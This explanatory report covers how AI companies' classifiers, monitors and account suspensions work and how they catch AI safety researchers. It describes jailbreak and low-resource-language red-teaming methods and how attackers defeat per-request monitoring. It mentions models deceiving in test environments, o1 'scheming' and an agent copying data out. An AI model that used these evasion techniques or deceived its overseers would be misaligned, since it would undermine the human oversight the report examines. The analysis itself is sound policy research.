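# Automated abuse detection and the suspension of AI safety researchers' accounts

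## Why do AI companies suspend accounts, and why does safety research look like abuse?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google monitor how people use their AI models and restrict or close accounts that appear to break their rules. The rules are meant to stop fraud, hacking, weapons work and similar abuse, but the same monitoring also flags AI safety researchers, who often have to make a model fail in order to study how it fails. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a model will explain how to make a poison has to ask it. Some researchers report losing access because of such work. Losing access can end research on closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer or its partners.

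### Accounts, policies and flags

People use a model through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to the model directly. In both cases, the company ties the requests to an account. Experiments that need thousands of requests usually use the API, where accounts belong to an organization, the unit the company bills. A whole research team often shares one organization.

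Anyone who opens an account agrees to the company's terms of service, which are a contract. The contract includes a usage policy, which sets out what people may do with the models. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for example, expressly include its usage policy. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that breaking the usage policy therefore also breaks the terms of service, and that the company can respond by closing the account or taking legal action.

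Companies rely on classifiers because staff could not read every request. A classifier is an automated system, often itself a language model, that sorts requests or answers by type of risk. It can attach a flag, which marks a request or an account as possibly breaking the rules but does not establish that it did. Some classifiers also block an answer immediately, though Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation of the Usage Policy." If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access". In this report, a suspension is any loss of access to a model or account, temporary or lasting, and a ban is a suspension that the company intends to be permanent.

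### Why companies act on accounts as well as requests

After a refusal, an attacker can easily rephrase the request, split it into parts, or wrap it in a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent. If the company only refused requests, the attacker could keep trying until something worked. The threat of suspension limits the number of tries.

According to an argument well known among AI safety researchers, a company might safely offer a model that attackers can jailbreak, so long as one catch ends the attacker's access. Suppose a small group without expert training wants a model's help to build a biological weapon. It needs at least 100 answers, because useful help is more like many hours of expert advice than one secret fact. Suppose also that the company's monitoring is poor and has only a 5% chance of catching each dangerous request. The chance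 that all 100 requests go undetected is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. The company would therefore catch the group before it finishes in about 99.4% of cases, even though it misses 95% of individual requests.

Multiplying the probabilities works only if each request carries a separate risk of detection. It doesn't work for an attacker who finds one phrasing that always fools the monitor, and the usual remedy is to run several different monitoring models side by side. The overall risk also depends on the number of attackers. If 200 such groups tried, the chance that at least one got through would be about 70%. A future model that could design a dangerous substance in a handful of answers would also give the monitor too few chances to catch an attacker. Computer crime is different because thousands of people already hack for a living, and a model mainly makes their labor cheaper.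 The company therefore has to limit the total volume of abuse, and can miss more of it.

A researcher who tests a model with 100 requests that the monitor cannot distinguish from an attacker's runs the same 99.4% risk of being caught at least once. The people who review the flagged request then decide what happens. In the proponents' version of the argument, reviewers permanently ban any user they find attempting a jailbreak, and the scheme includes only testers whom the company has approved.

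The other reason for looking at accounts is that an account's history can show what a single request does not. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, gives two examples from outside biology. A Russia-based buyer used Claude to evade European trade controls through price inquiries, tender documents and supplier searches that were, in Anthropic's words, "individually mundane". A China-based studio ran more than 4,700 fake dating personas on Claude from instructions that read like those of an ordinary companion app, so nobody who looked at one conversation could have seen the fraud. Companies often act against groups of linked accounts for the same reason. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since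 February 2024.

A careful safety experiment leaves much the same request history as a persistent attack. Like an attacker, the tester repeats a forbidden request in many wordings, notes which ones work, and builds on those.

### Two biology cases from 2026

On July 25, 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into what people had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* mentions queries about spreading pathogens through the air and about measles variants that resist vaccines. According to The Decoder's summary, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, hundreds of users had made such requests since the summer of 2025, and some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended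 the accounts but did not inform the authorities, which the law does not require it to do.

These details come from the newspaper's reporting, not from a disclosure by OpenAI, and The Decoder doesn't break the users down by motive, so it is unclear how many meant harm. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals got in the way of health researchers. A company that refuses less often to accommodate legitimate users relies more on measures taken after the model answers, in this case account suspension.

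The second case comes from Anthropic's own September 2026 report, which describes five instances in which working scientists used Claude for research that could also serve a weapons program. In the first, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project that would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to study how it spreads and evades immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further despite the block. It found that the request came from a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform routed its traffic through the United States to hide its origin and used zero data retention, under which Anthropic does not store a customer's requests and answers. It also sent a competitor's model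 the prompts that Claude would refuse.

The remaining cases were less clear-cut:

- A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude from a blocked region, under an automatically generated username. Because classifiers guarded the stronger models, the researcher got only as far as Anthropic's weakest ones.
- A customer of an unauthorized reseller had a strong model draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier let it through, since the stated aim was to weaken the virus.
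- Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins with largely therapeutic goals. One told Claude to keep descriptions of the agents vague in official progress reports.

Anthropic banned the accounts but wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." According to the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company withheld names, countries and the exact agents partly because it was unsure of the scientists' aims. Without those details, outsiders cannot check Anthropic's reading of the evidence. Some of that evidence could also be read differently, because people in a blocked country have to hide their location to use Claude for anything. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic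 says it banned the toxin researchers for evading its regional limits, not for the biology.

As far as Anthropic's account shows, none of these people were AI safety researchers. But the case is relevant to safety research because it shows that a scientific career is weak evidence that someone's work is harmless. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons program, where most of the thousands of employees mistakenly believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in such fields, and that a company needs some stored data and some knowledge of the account and the institution behind it. Bans also have limits, as the operator of the chikungunya platform showed by returning within days.

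### Three kinds of research that resemble misuse

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. In one harmless test, a researcher takes a question that a model refuses in English, translates it into a language that is rare in the training data, and records whether the model still refuses. Red teamers have found real weaknesses this way, and Longpre and colleagues list work on such languages among the discoveries that outsiders made after models were released. The test is only useful if the prompt is one that an attacker might send.

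Dangerous-domain research tests what models know or can do in areas such as biological weapons or hacking. Developers also do this research, and Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) treats measuring the potential for misuse as part of responsible development. An outsider might give a model 200 virology exam questions and compare its score with graduate students' scores. Nobody learns to make anything from this test, but 200 virology questions in an account's history can look like abuse.

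A misalignment experiment tries to elicit or create unwanted goals or behavior in a model, such as deception. The experiment tests the model, but the researcher plays a role to draw the behavior out. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own researchers found Claude Opus 4.6 more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants when told to "single-mindedly optimize a narrow objective" in certain test environments. A student could try something similar with a toy auction in which all the other bidders are computer programs, so no real person loses money. But a classifier given only one exchange could mistake the instructions and the model's lies for the planning of a fraud.

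In all three cases, the work's legitimacy depends on facts outside the text: who the researcher is, what happens to the output, or whether the victim exists. A researcher can add a sentence to explain, but so can an attacker, and Anthropic reports that sophisticated users rely on the dual-use nature of biology for "plausible deniability".

By one definition, AI safety research also includes work that companies' usage policies normally prohibit. Longpre and colleagues start from the US Department of Justice's description of good-faith security research, which is testing done solely to find or fix flaws and designed to avoid harm. They extend it to AI by including attempts to elicit any unwanted behavior that a company's usage policy normally disallows.

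### What the current rules forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's policy, Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) all forbid users to get around the companies' safeguards. The maker of the Grok chatbot, previously xAI, calls itself SpaceXSI in that policy. The date for Anthropic's policy comes from ConductAtlas, a site that analyzes such policies.

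| Company | In force since | Forbidden | Who may do it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 20, 2026 | "unsolicited safety testing"; "circumventing our safeguards" | "specific partners" with "case-by-case exceptions" |
| Anthropic | November 12, 2026 | intentionally bypassing guardrails, "e.g., jailbreaking or prompt injection" | anyone with "prior authorization from Anthropic" |
| Google | July 30, 2026 | "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting or prompt injection" | participants in "our safety and bug testing programs" |
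| SpaceXSI | August 14, 2026 | "Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" | members of "an official Red Team" or holders of "official written consent" |

Google is the only one of the four to mention science as a possible ground for an exception. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids circumventing safety filters, but adds that the company "may make exceptions" on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where the public benefit clearly outweighs the harm. This is hard to reconcile with the contract, which allows only Google's own testing programs. The policy also doesn't promise an exception, so a researcher who relies on it could find out only afterwards whether Google agrees.

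Anthropic's policy has an exception for security research, but it covers only computer systems that the researcher owns or has the owner's authorization to test. A security tester may use Claude to probe their own server, but attacking Claude requires Anthropic's authorization because Anthropic owns it.

OpenAI's "unsolicited safety testing" is the broadest and least clear of these terms, and OpenAI does not define it in the policy. It could mean testing OpenAI's models, using those models to test other people's systems, or both. In a passage on training rival models, the same policy allows "model evaluation and benchmarking". The virology exam described above is a benchmark and arguably also a safety test, and it is unclear from the policy which way OpenAI would treat it.

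xAI, the maker of Grok, has tightened its wording. An earlier version of its *Acceptable Use Policy* made an exception for people with the company's "official blessing", while the current version requires written consent. The social network X, which offers Grok to its users, has also tightened its terms. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, had found an explicit ban on jailbreaking in the terms that X was to apply from January 15, 2026.

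In 2024, Longpre and colleagues objected that rules of this type, written to deter malicious users, also restrict good-faith research. They proposed a safe harbor, a promise not to punish such research. Red teaming without permission plainly violates the current rules at all four companies. Whether dangerous-domain research does depends on its content. A quiz about viruses is not weapons development, though a classifier may confuse the two. None of the four companies' rules mention misalignment experiments by name. A student who runs the toy auction may well be within Anthropic's rules, but would have no authorization to show if a classifier mistook the experiment for fraud.

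## How does a flagged request become a suspended account?

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their enforcement in help articles and developer guides. At both companies, a flag on one request may only delay or block an answer, and the account is mainly at risk when flags accumulate. Neither company states in these documents how many flags it tolerates, so a research team can find out what the next step is but not how close it is to reaching it.

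### OpenAI's three steps for biology and chemistry

OpenAI's developer guide for its API, *Safety checks*, describes three steps. OpenAI first sorts each request by risk. If an organization's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue past a stated time limit, usually seven days, the whole organization loses access to the model.

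The steps were the same in June 2026 and late November. The only model OpenAI names in them is GPT-5, from August 2025, but the process seems to cover current models too, because the June heading referred to "GPT-5 and forward" and the sample code in the November version calls GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI currently applies these blocks to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, and it reserves the right to change the criteria with new releases.

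Before suspending an account, OpenAI may delay the model's answers. Users normally see an answer as the model produces it, which is called streaming. If a user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can hold the answer back while it runs more checks, and start streaming it only if it passes.

In June 2026, OpenAI also explained that many recent risky requests about biology or cybersecurity could lead to extra checks on all of an account's requests, whatever their subject. The checks had no fixed duration, and new risky requests could prolong them. By late July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer mentioned this rule. OpenAI may have dropped the rule or only the explanation. In both versions, OpenAI stressed that a notice about extra checks does not by itself mean that the user broke the usage policy.

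Such checks can distort an experiment even if no suspension follows. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of 200 virology questions a model refuses to answer, and a separate filter blocks 20 answers that the model would have given. A script that counts every missing answer as a refusal then overstates the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Testers who work with OpenAI's approval can avoid this problem. According to the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, a biosecurity group, OpenAI switched off its biology filters while the group tested that model.

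OpenAI describes the role of its staff only in general terms. According to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a blocked answer triggers an automated review, and people join in "when needed". The company may then suspend the account, investigate the user further and, in egregious cases, notify the police. OpenAI writes on its transparency page that its team "may review flagged content". Neither source commits the company to having a person review a case before an organization loses access.

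### What safety identifiers change

Many organizations on the API are companies whose customers use the model through an app. If one customer asks for help with a pathogen and OpenAI blocks the whole organization, everyone else who uses the app loses access to the model too. To avoid this, OpenAI lets organizations send an optional safety identifier with each request, a code that shows which end user made it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to hash the username or email address, which converts it into a fixed code that does not reveal the name. OpenAI can then see, for example, that one user sent 40 risky requests without knowing who that user is.

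Identifiers let OpenAI block one user without blocking the rest of the organization. After what it calls a "high confidence policy violation", OpenAI blocks the user's identifier, and every later GPT-5 request with that identifier fails. The block appears to be permanent, because OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", so a false positive at this stage would be hard to correct. The guide included that sentence in June and still did in late November.

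Identifiers reduce the risk to the other users but do not eliminate it. OpenAI expects the organization to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and it warns that the whole organization can still lose access after repeated violations. It is also unclear how identifiers apply to a research team. OpenAI recommends them for "products where individual users interact with a model". A lab in which six people run scripts is not obviously a product, and the guide gives no advice for such a lab.

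An organization can look up the safety cases that OpenAI has opened. According to OpenAI's technical reference *Safety*, each record contains either a warning or a deactivation notice, but the reason field can be empty. A team could learn that OpenAI had blocked a colleague without learning which experiment caused it. An ordinary developer describes a similar problem in *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum. The developer says that OpenAI sent a warning over routine business software and did not identify the prompt responsible when it replied to an appeal.

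### Shorter suspensions for cybersecurity

OpenAI's separate rules for suspected hacking are milder on paper. *Cybersecurity checks* covers API models that the company rates High (such as GPT-5.6 Cyber) or Critical (such as GPT-6 Cyber) for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, an internal system for grading dangerous capabilities. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily limit access while it reviews the activity. Requests then fail with an error code for the cybersecurity policy.

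If the organization sends user identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, "after human review and warnings". If the organization doesn't send them, it may lose access entirely. OpenAI mentions no prior review or warning in that case.

OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity rules both mention seven days, but for different things. In biology, an organization usually has seven days to stop after a warning, and OpenAI gives no end date for the loss of access that follows. In cybersecurity, seven days seems to be the length of the suspension. OpenAI mentions this period only when it tells customers to contact support if they need access back sooner, and doesn't say when it begins.

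OpenAI acknowledges that it is still calibrating the cybersecurity checks and that they may flag legitimate security research, which is a good reason for short suspensions. The difference from biology also fits the earlier point that computer crime is a problem of total volume, though OpenAI does not give this as its reason. OpenAI warns that it may block, slow or reroute requests even from security professionals it has approved for fewer restrictions.

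### Warnings and closures for whole accounts

The developer guides mainly cover access to particular models. For accounts more broadly, including those on ChatGPT, OpenAI distinguishes between a warning, a temporary suspension and permanent closure. A warning leaves the account open, but OpenAI may close it permanently if the user does not resolve the problem by the deadline in the warning. OpenAI sends warnings for "some policy violations", which implies that other violations can lead to closure without a warning.

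OpenAI's reasons for issuing a warning include attempts to get around safety filters, which most red teaming involves. Research on dangerous topics is in a somewhat better position, since OpenAI also says that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to permanent closure of an account. That gives a researcher who asks 200 plain questions about viruses a defense that is unavailable to one who uses jailbreaks to ask the same questions.

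### When the model's behavior is the trigger

OpenAI also monitors agents, which are models that take actions such as moving files or running programs to complete tasks. These flags concern the model's conduct. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, an automated system reviews the agent's reasoning and actions as the agent works. It looks for cases where the agent may have misread its instructions in a way that matters, for example by sending out sensitive data or deleting files. The system can stop the conversation, and the API offers no general way to resume it.

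Monitoring that cuts runs short can interfere with misalignment experiments. Suppose a researcher fills a test server with invented customer records and runs an agent 100 times to see whether it ever copies them to an outside address. If the agent tries to do so in eight runs, the monitoring is most likely to stop those eight. The researcher would have complete records of the 92 runs in which the agent behaved well, but may have only partial records of the others. OpenAI doesn't explain whether repeated stops count against the account.

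### Anthropic's classifiers and warning thresholds

Anthropic can run several classifiers on the same conversation, each for a different kind of harm, so one test prompt could produce more than one flag. A request for a scam email with a malicious attachment might set off both a fraud classifier and a malware classifier. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) and *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) both describe the classifiers as Claude models that are prompted (given written instructions about what to look for) or fine-tuned (trained further for the task).

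A flag can affect the answer, the account or both. Anthropic may add instructions that steer Claude's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it stops Claude from answering. On its Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic blocks two groups of cybersecurity requests: work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and work with legitimate defensive uses, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities. Vetted users can apply to have blocks adjusted for the second group, but not the first, so a researcher who wants to measure whether Claude will write ransomware cannot get an adjustment that way.

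Anthropic investigates accounts for patterns of violations and reserves termination for severe cases. In its help article on appeals, Anthropic writes that it links warnings for API customers to "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior across their entire API account". One person's experiment in a shared account therefore counts toward a total that affects everyone who uses it. Anthropic gives no number for the thresholds and no period over which it measures them.

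It is also unclear whether a team could limit the damage by telling Anthropic which member sent each request. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, a guide to a service that passes requests to several AI companies, lists Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI as companies that can receive such identifiers. But Anthropic does not mention these identifiers when it explains its warnings.

Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization to find abuse that shows up only over many conversations. Software condenses each interaction into a short summary, then analyzes the summaries together for signs of a problem with the account. Anthropic monitors possible hacking and the use of Claude's ability to operate a computer this way. The method's accuracy depends on what the summaries include. If they recorded 40 requests for malicious code but left out the scoring instructions that came with each one, a benchmark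 would look like an attack.

### What changes when the company stores nothing

A reviewer can read only what the company has kept. By default, OpenAI keeps API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI considers it necessary to prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. With OpenAI's approval, customers can use zero data retention, which keeps prompts and answers out of the logs, except for images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

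OpenAI still monitors customers who have zero data retention. Under the cybersecurity rules, it applies much the same process to them and can still suspend one identifier or the whole organization. It may also reject individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through a streamed answer. OpenAI does not explain how it adds up suspicious activity without storing the requests, but it could keep a count of the classifiers' results.

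The company loses the ability to read requests together. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks for these customers judged every interaction separately. Such checks can miss the kind of pattern described earlier. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which a user asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

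OpenAI's solution, Private Safety Processing, uses automated systems to compare conversations that the customer stores, or that OpenAI stores under encryption keys held by the customer. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of the suspected activity. OpenAI wants the system to catch people who coordinate across accounts, who "disguise threats as routine research", or who repeatedly probe its safeguards, which red teamers also do.

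Starting with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic has by default stored prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies this rule even to customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Storage was compulsory at first, and Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. Eligible businesses can now temporarily use the Fable models without storage while Anthropic introduces a system in which customers hold the data themselves. Anthropic's classifiers and enforcement still apply to all of these businesses' traffic.

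When a provider stores less of a research team's content, the team gains privacy but loses evidence in its favor. For example, a reviewer who sees only a category and a severity can't tell that 3,000 prompts are numbered exam questions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which describes the new system, accepts that having a person look at a flag helps to clear false positives, but the company leaves that job to the customer's own staff. Under OpenAI's system, a customer contesting a decision can choose to share the relevant content, but only if it has kept its own records.

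OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's zero data retention for certain models, by written notice, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store the content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it.

Records of a flag can also outlast a 30-day log. Anthropic said in an older privacy notice that it kept flagged prompts from its consumer services for up to two years and classification scores for seven. Those periods may have changed since.

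### Signals other than content

Companies also look at signals from an account that have little to do with what the user typed, and normal research habits can produce several of them.

Anthropic lists creating an account from an unsupported country among its reasons for a ban. A team whose members live in several countries, or whose scripts run on a rented server abroad, may therefore have to explain where its requests come from.

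Another signal is a sudden change in volume. Anthropic compares an account's activity with typical patterns of use and treats unusual spikes as possible signs of abuse. Automated experiments tend to come in bursts. A researcher may spend three weeks designing a test and then send 3,000 requests in an afternoon. Someone using a stolen API key (the password that a program uses to reach the model) could cause the same kind of spike. Anthropic's new system for businesses also looks for stolen keys. OpenAI lists "abnormal usage that raises compliance concerns" among its grounds for a warning, and it may close accounts that share API keys in violation of its terms.

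Links between accounts can also lead to a suspension. Anthropic forbids coordinating malicious activity across several accounts, or using them to send identical or similar inputs that break its policy. Replicating a study can resemble this, because two labs that run the same public set of jailbreak prompts send identical forbidden requests from separate accounts. The policy also forbids giving a banned person access through another account, so if Anthropic bans one member of a team, a colleague who lets that member finish the experiment on a different account puts that account at risk too.

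Bulk querying can suggest that someone is trying to copy a model through distillation, which involves collecting many of its answers and training another model on them. A broad safety benchmark also collects many answers, and the company cannot see whether they are later used for training. Some safety research does involve training, for instance when a team trains a small model on Claude's answers to see whether bad habits carry over. Anthropic's policy forbids such training without prior authorization, whatever the purpose.

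Companies also gather information outside their own services. Anthropic monitors social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums, and OpenAI acts on reports from users. A red teamer who posts a working jailbreak could attract a company's attention even if no classifier flagged the original test.

If Anthropic pauses a whole organization because of unusual activity, even members whose own accounts are in good standing lose access to it. They see a notice when they log in and can ask for a review.

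### An example: six researchers in one organization

Suppose six university researchers share one organization on OpenAI's API and have no special permission for safety tests. One of them spends ten days testing whether a model gives dangerous answers about pathogens, sending 300 prompts a day. The other five use the organization to write code and translate interviews. If OpenAI's classifiers rated only 5% of the test prompts as high-risk, the organization would collect 15 flags a day, or 150 over the whole test.

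The table shows what OpenAI's published rules allow it to do in response to this test and to a similar hacking test run on a model that the cybersecurity rules cover.

| Subject of the test | Identifiers? | Who may lose access | For how long | What OpenAI leaves unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | No | All six researchers, if high-risk requests continue after the warning period | No end date | How many flags lead to a warning, and who receives the email |
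| Biology | Yes | The tester after a "high confidence" violation; all six after repeated violations | The tester's identifier stays blocked | Whether a person reviews the case, and how many violations are too many |
| Hacking | No | All six | Apparently seven days | Whether a review or warning comes first |
| Hacking | Yes | The tester, after human review and warnings | Apparently seven days | What happens if the test then resumes |

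In the biology test without identifiers, whether the lab loses access can depend on when the warning email arrives. If it arrives at the end of day 2, the usual seven days run out at the end of day 9. The tester's last 300 prompts come after that deadline, and all six researchers can lose access to the model. If the email arrives at the end of day 4, the seven days run until the end of day 11, after the test is over. The lab could lose access or only receive a warning for the same 3,000 prompts, depending on a threshold that OpenAI doesn't publish. If the email goes to an administrator who is away for a week, the tester may not learn of the problem until the requests stop working.

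Identifiers help the other five, because OpenAI can attribute all 150 flags to the tester and block that person alone. The tester may be worse off than without identifiers. OpenAI's case records allow for a warning to an identifier, but its guide does not guarantee one or give the user seven days to stop. It is unclear whether the tester's flags still count toward the organization's total. If they do, the other five could lose access later.

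Suppose OpenAI suspends the whole organization for seven days at the end of day 2 of the hacking test. The five colleagues lose a week's work on that model. The tester has sent 600 prompts before the suspension and can send another 300 on day 10, so the test ends with 900 of its 3,000 prompts sent. If each user's requests carry an identifier, the colleagues keep working while a reviewer looks at the tester's requests. If the lab uses zero data retention, OpenAI may also reject individual prompts, which leaves gaps in the results.

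A human reviewer might recognize the prompts as a safety test and still find a violation, because OpenAI's usage policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing". OpenAI has not published how its reviewers treat tests that are plainly research but that the company did not approve.

If the lab ran the same test on Claude through a shared API account, Anthropic would add the violations it detected to one total for all six researchers. Anthropic's explanation of warnings includes no deadline like OpenAI's seven days, so the lab could not tell from it how long the tester had to stop.

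## Which researchers have been warned or suspended, and for what?

Most people who have publicly reported a warning or suspension were security specialists, artists or ordinary developers. Only a few were doing AI safety research. The companies have rarely commented on individual cases. The 2024 safe harbor proposal by Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors makes the broadest claim about researchers.

### Suspensions at four companies before March 2024

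Longpre and colleagues wrote that they knew of suspensions "in the course of public interest research" at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection (which made the chatbot Pi) and Midjourney (which runs an image generator). Midjourney had suspended researchers most often. The group withheld details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity.

The list of four companies implies at least one suspension at each, but the group gives no total, and the same person could have lost accounts at several of them. It is also unclear which rules the companies cited, whether anyone got an account back, and what the unnamed researchers were testing. The co-authors' expertise covers privacy, security and law as well as AI safety, and "public interest research" could equally mean checking whether a chatbot leaks phone numbers or whether it will help with a weapon.

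The claim still deserves some weight because the 23 people who put their names to it, most of them at universities such as MIT, Princeton and Stanford, were describing their own line of work. They also acknowledged that although many researchers hesitated to red team OpenAI's models, OpenAI's enforcement was "often lax". Much of the remaining work used Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model that researchers could run without an account that could be suspended. In early 2024, a suspension was a real possibility but probably not the usual result of a jailbreak study.

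### Reid Southen's Midjourney bans

The only case the group described by name is that of co-author Reid Southen, a concept artist who has worked on films such as *The Matrix Resurrections* and *The Hunger Games*. In December 2023, Southen tried an early release of Midjourney's version 6 and noticed that some of its images closely matched stills from well-known films, including *Joker*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, reported in a newsletter that Midjourney revoked Southen's access and deleted the account's history the same day.

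Marcus and Southen then tested Midjourney together for about two weeks. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, published in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in January 2024, describes how they made the prompts steadily less specific. Southen began by naming films and got images nearly identical to shots from them. To see whether a user could copy a film by accident, the pair next described characters without naming them or their films. Midjourney still drew recognizable versions of Darth Vader and Luke Skywalker. Finally, they asked for no particular film and found that the single word "screencap" produced images that closely resembled film frames.

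The prompts and images were public, and according to the article, other people widely reproduced the effect within two days. The tests show that Midjourney could copy a film even for a user who had not asked for a copy, but they don't measure how often it copies films in normal use.

Midjourney banned Southen after the first results appeared and again after Southen reported more from a new account. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, Southen opened "two additional accounts" to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too. The total is three bans if those two include the new account and four if they don't; three is the count in the article's summary. Midjourney kept the subscription fees, and Longpre and colleagues note that such losses soon add up to hundreds of dollars. They also describe blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses, which make it harder to open another account.

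Midjourney gave Southen no warning and no reason. Marcus and Southen believe the company wanted to suppress their findings, and the timing supports this. They also point out that just before Christmas, Midjourney added a clause against trying to violate other people's intellectual property, with legal action or a permanent ban as possible penalties. That clause could easily cover a user who tries to produce copies in order to document them.

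The bans may also have been routine enforcement of Midjourney's terms. The terms already mentioned infringement when Marcus reported the first ban, and generating dozens of film stills looks like infringement whatever the purpose. The later bans were on accounts that Southen had opened after being banned, which most online services would treat as evasion. Without a statement from Midjourney, nobody outside the company can say which explanation is right. The bans are well documented for a self-reported case, but every report of them comes from Southen or from people who wrote with Southen.

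Whether this was AI safety research depends on the definition. Marcus calls it red teaming, and it meets Longpre and colleagues' broad definition because Southen was eliciting behavior that the company's rules disallowed. But the harm at issue was copyright infringement rather than weapons or deceptive models.

### Two more bans over what Midjourney would draw

Tim Boucher, an independent AI researcher in Canada, lost access to Midjourney in early 2024 after finding a hole in its nudity filter. The Debrief's *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney's Nude Image Generation Banned From Platform* reports that Boucher found the problem by accident when the prompt "dystopian resort" produced nude images for a book project. The Debrief then ran its own tests with Boucher's support and got the same result from "beach party". Less than 24 hours later, Midjourney told Boucher about the ban but gave no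 reason. By the time the article appeared, it had not answered The Debrief's questions or Boucher's requests for a refund and for an explanation under Canadian privacy law.

Journalists repeated the test, so the flaw is better established than in most such cases, but the motive for the ban is unclear. Midjourney's guidelines acknowledged that innocent prompts sometimes produce forbidden images and asked users to delete those images. Boucher and The Debrief had gone on to generate more, so an ordinary filter or moderator could have acted without knowing that anyone was investigating. The Daily Dot soon found that similar prompts still worked, so Midjourney had imposed the ban before fixing the flaw.

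A demonstration can be hard to separate from the harm it demonstrates, as an earlier case shows. In May 2023, an artist posted realistic fake images of politicians cheating on their wives to warn that AI would "revolutionize the blackmail industry". Midjourney banned the artist. Futurism called the stunt reasonably well meant but expressed relief at the ban, with an election coming. Unlike Southen's film stills, these images showed real people doing things they had not done, and anyone could copy them without the explanation.

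### OpenAI's warnings about o1's hidden reasoning

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI hid these steps, known as the chain of thought, and showed users a summary written by a second model. Some users tried to get o1 to reveal the original. Landymore, in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, reports that OpenAI emailed users to tell them it had flagged their requests for "attempting to circumvent safeguards". Further violations could cost them access to the model. ("Strawberry" was o1's code name.)

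One recipient was Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bug bounty program for generative AI, which paid outsiders to report flaws. Figueroa posted on X that the email had come after a series of jailbreaks, and complained that such warnings hindered red teaming meant to improve safety.

The trigger is uncertain. Some users blamed the phrase "reasoning trace" and others thought the word "reasoning" was enough, but they were guessing from their recent prompts. Figueroa had been jailbreaking the model, which alone could have set off a flag. The warnings themselves are better supported, since several users reported emails with the same wording. These were warnings, not suspensions, and Landymore doesn't describe anyone who later lost access.

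OpenAI gave a safety reason for hiding the reasoning. If users could read it, OpenAI would have to train or filter it to follow the company's content rules, and its staff would then no longer see the model's raw "thinking". OpenAI also acknowledged that it wanted to keep competitors from benefiting from the reasoning.

The first of these arguments is serious, because a chain of thought that a company has cleaned up for the public is less useful for catching a model that plans to deceive someone. But it only justifies hiding the text from users in general, and hiding it leaves outsiders dependent on the company's own reading of the evidence. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, noted in *OpenAI's Latest Threats Make a Mockery of Its Claims to Openness* that only OpenAI's safety team and two outside evaluators could see the reasoning, and argued that the evaluators had too little time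 and access to give firm assurances. One of them, Apollo Research, had found signs that o1 was "scheming", and the hidden reasoning was the obvious place for a researcher to follow up on that finding.

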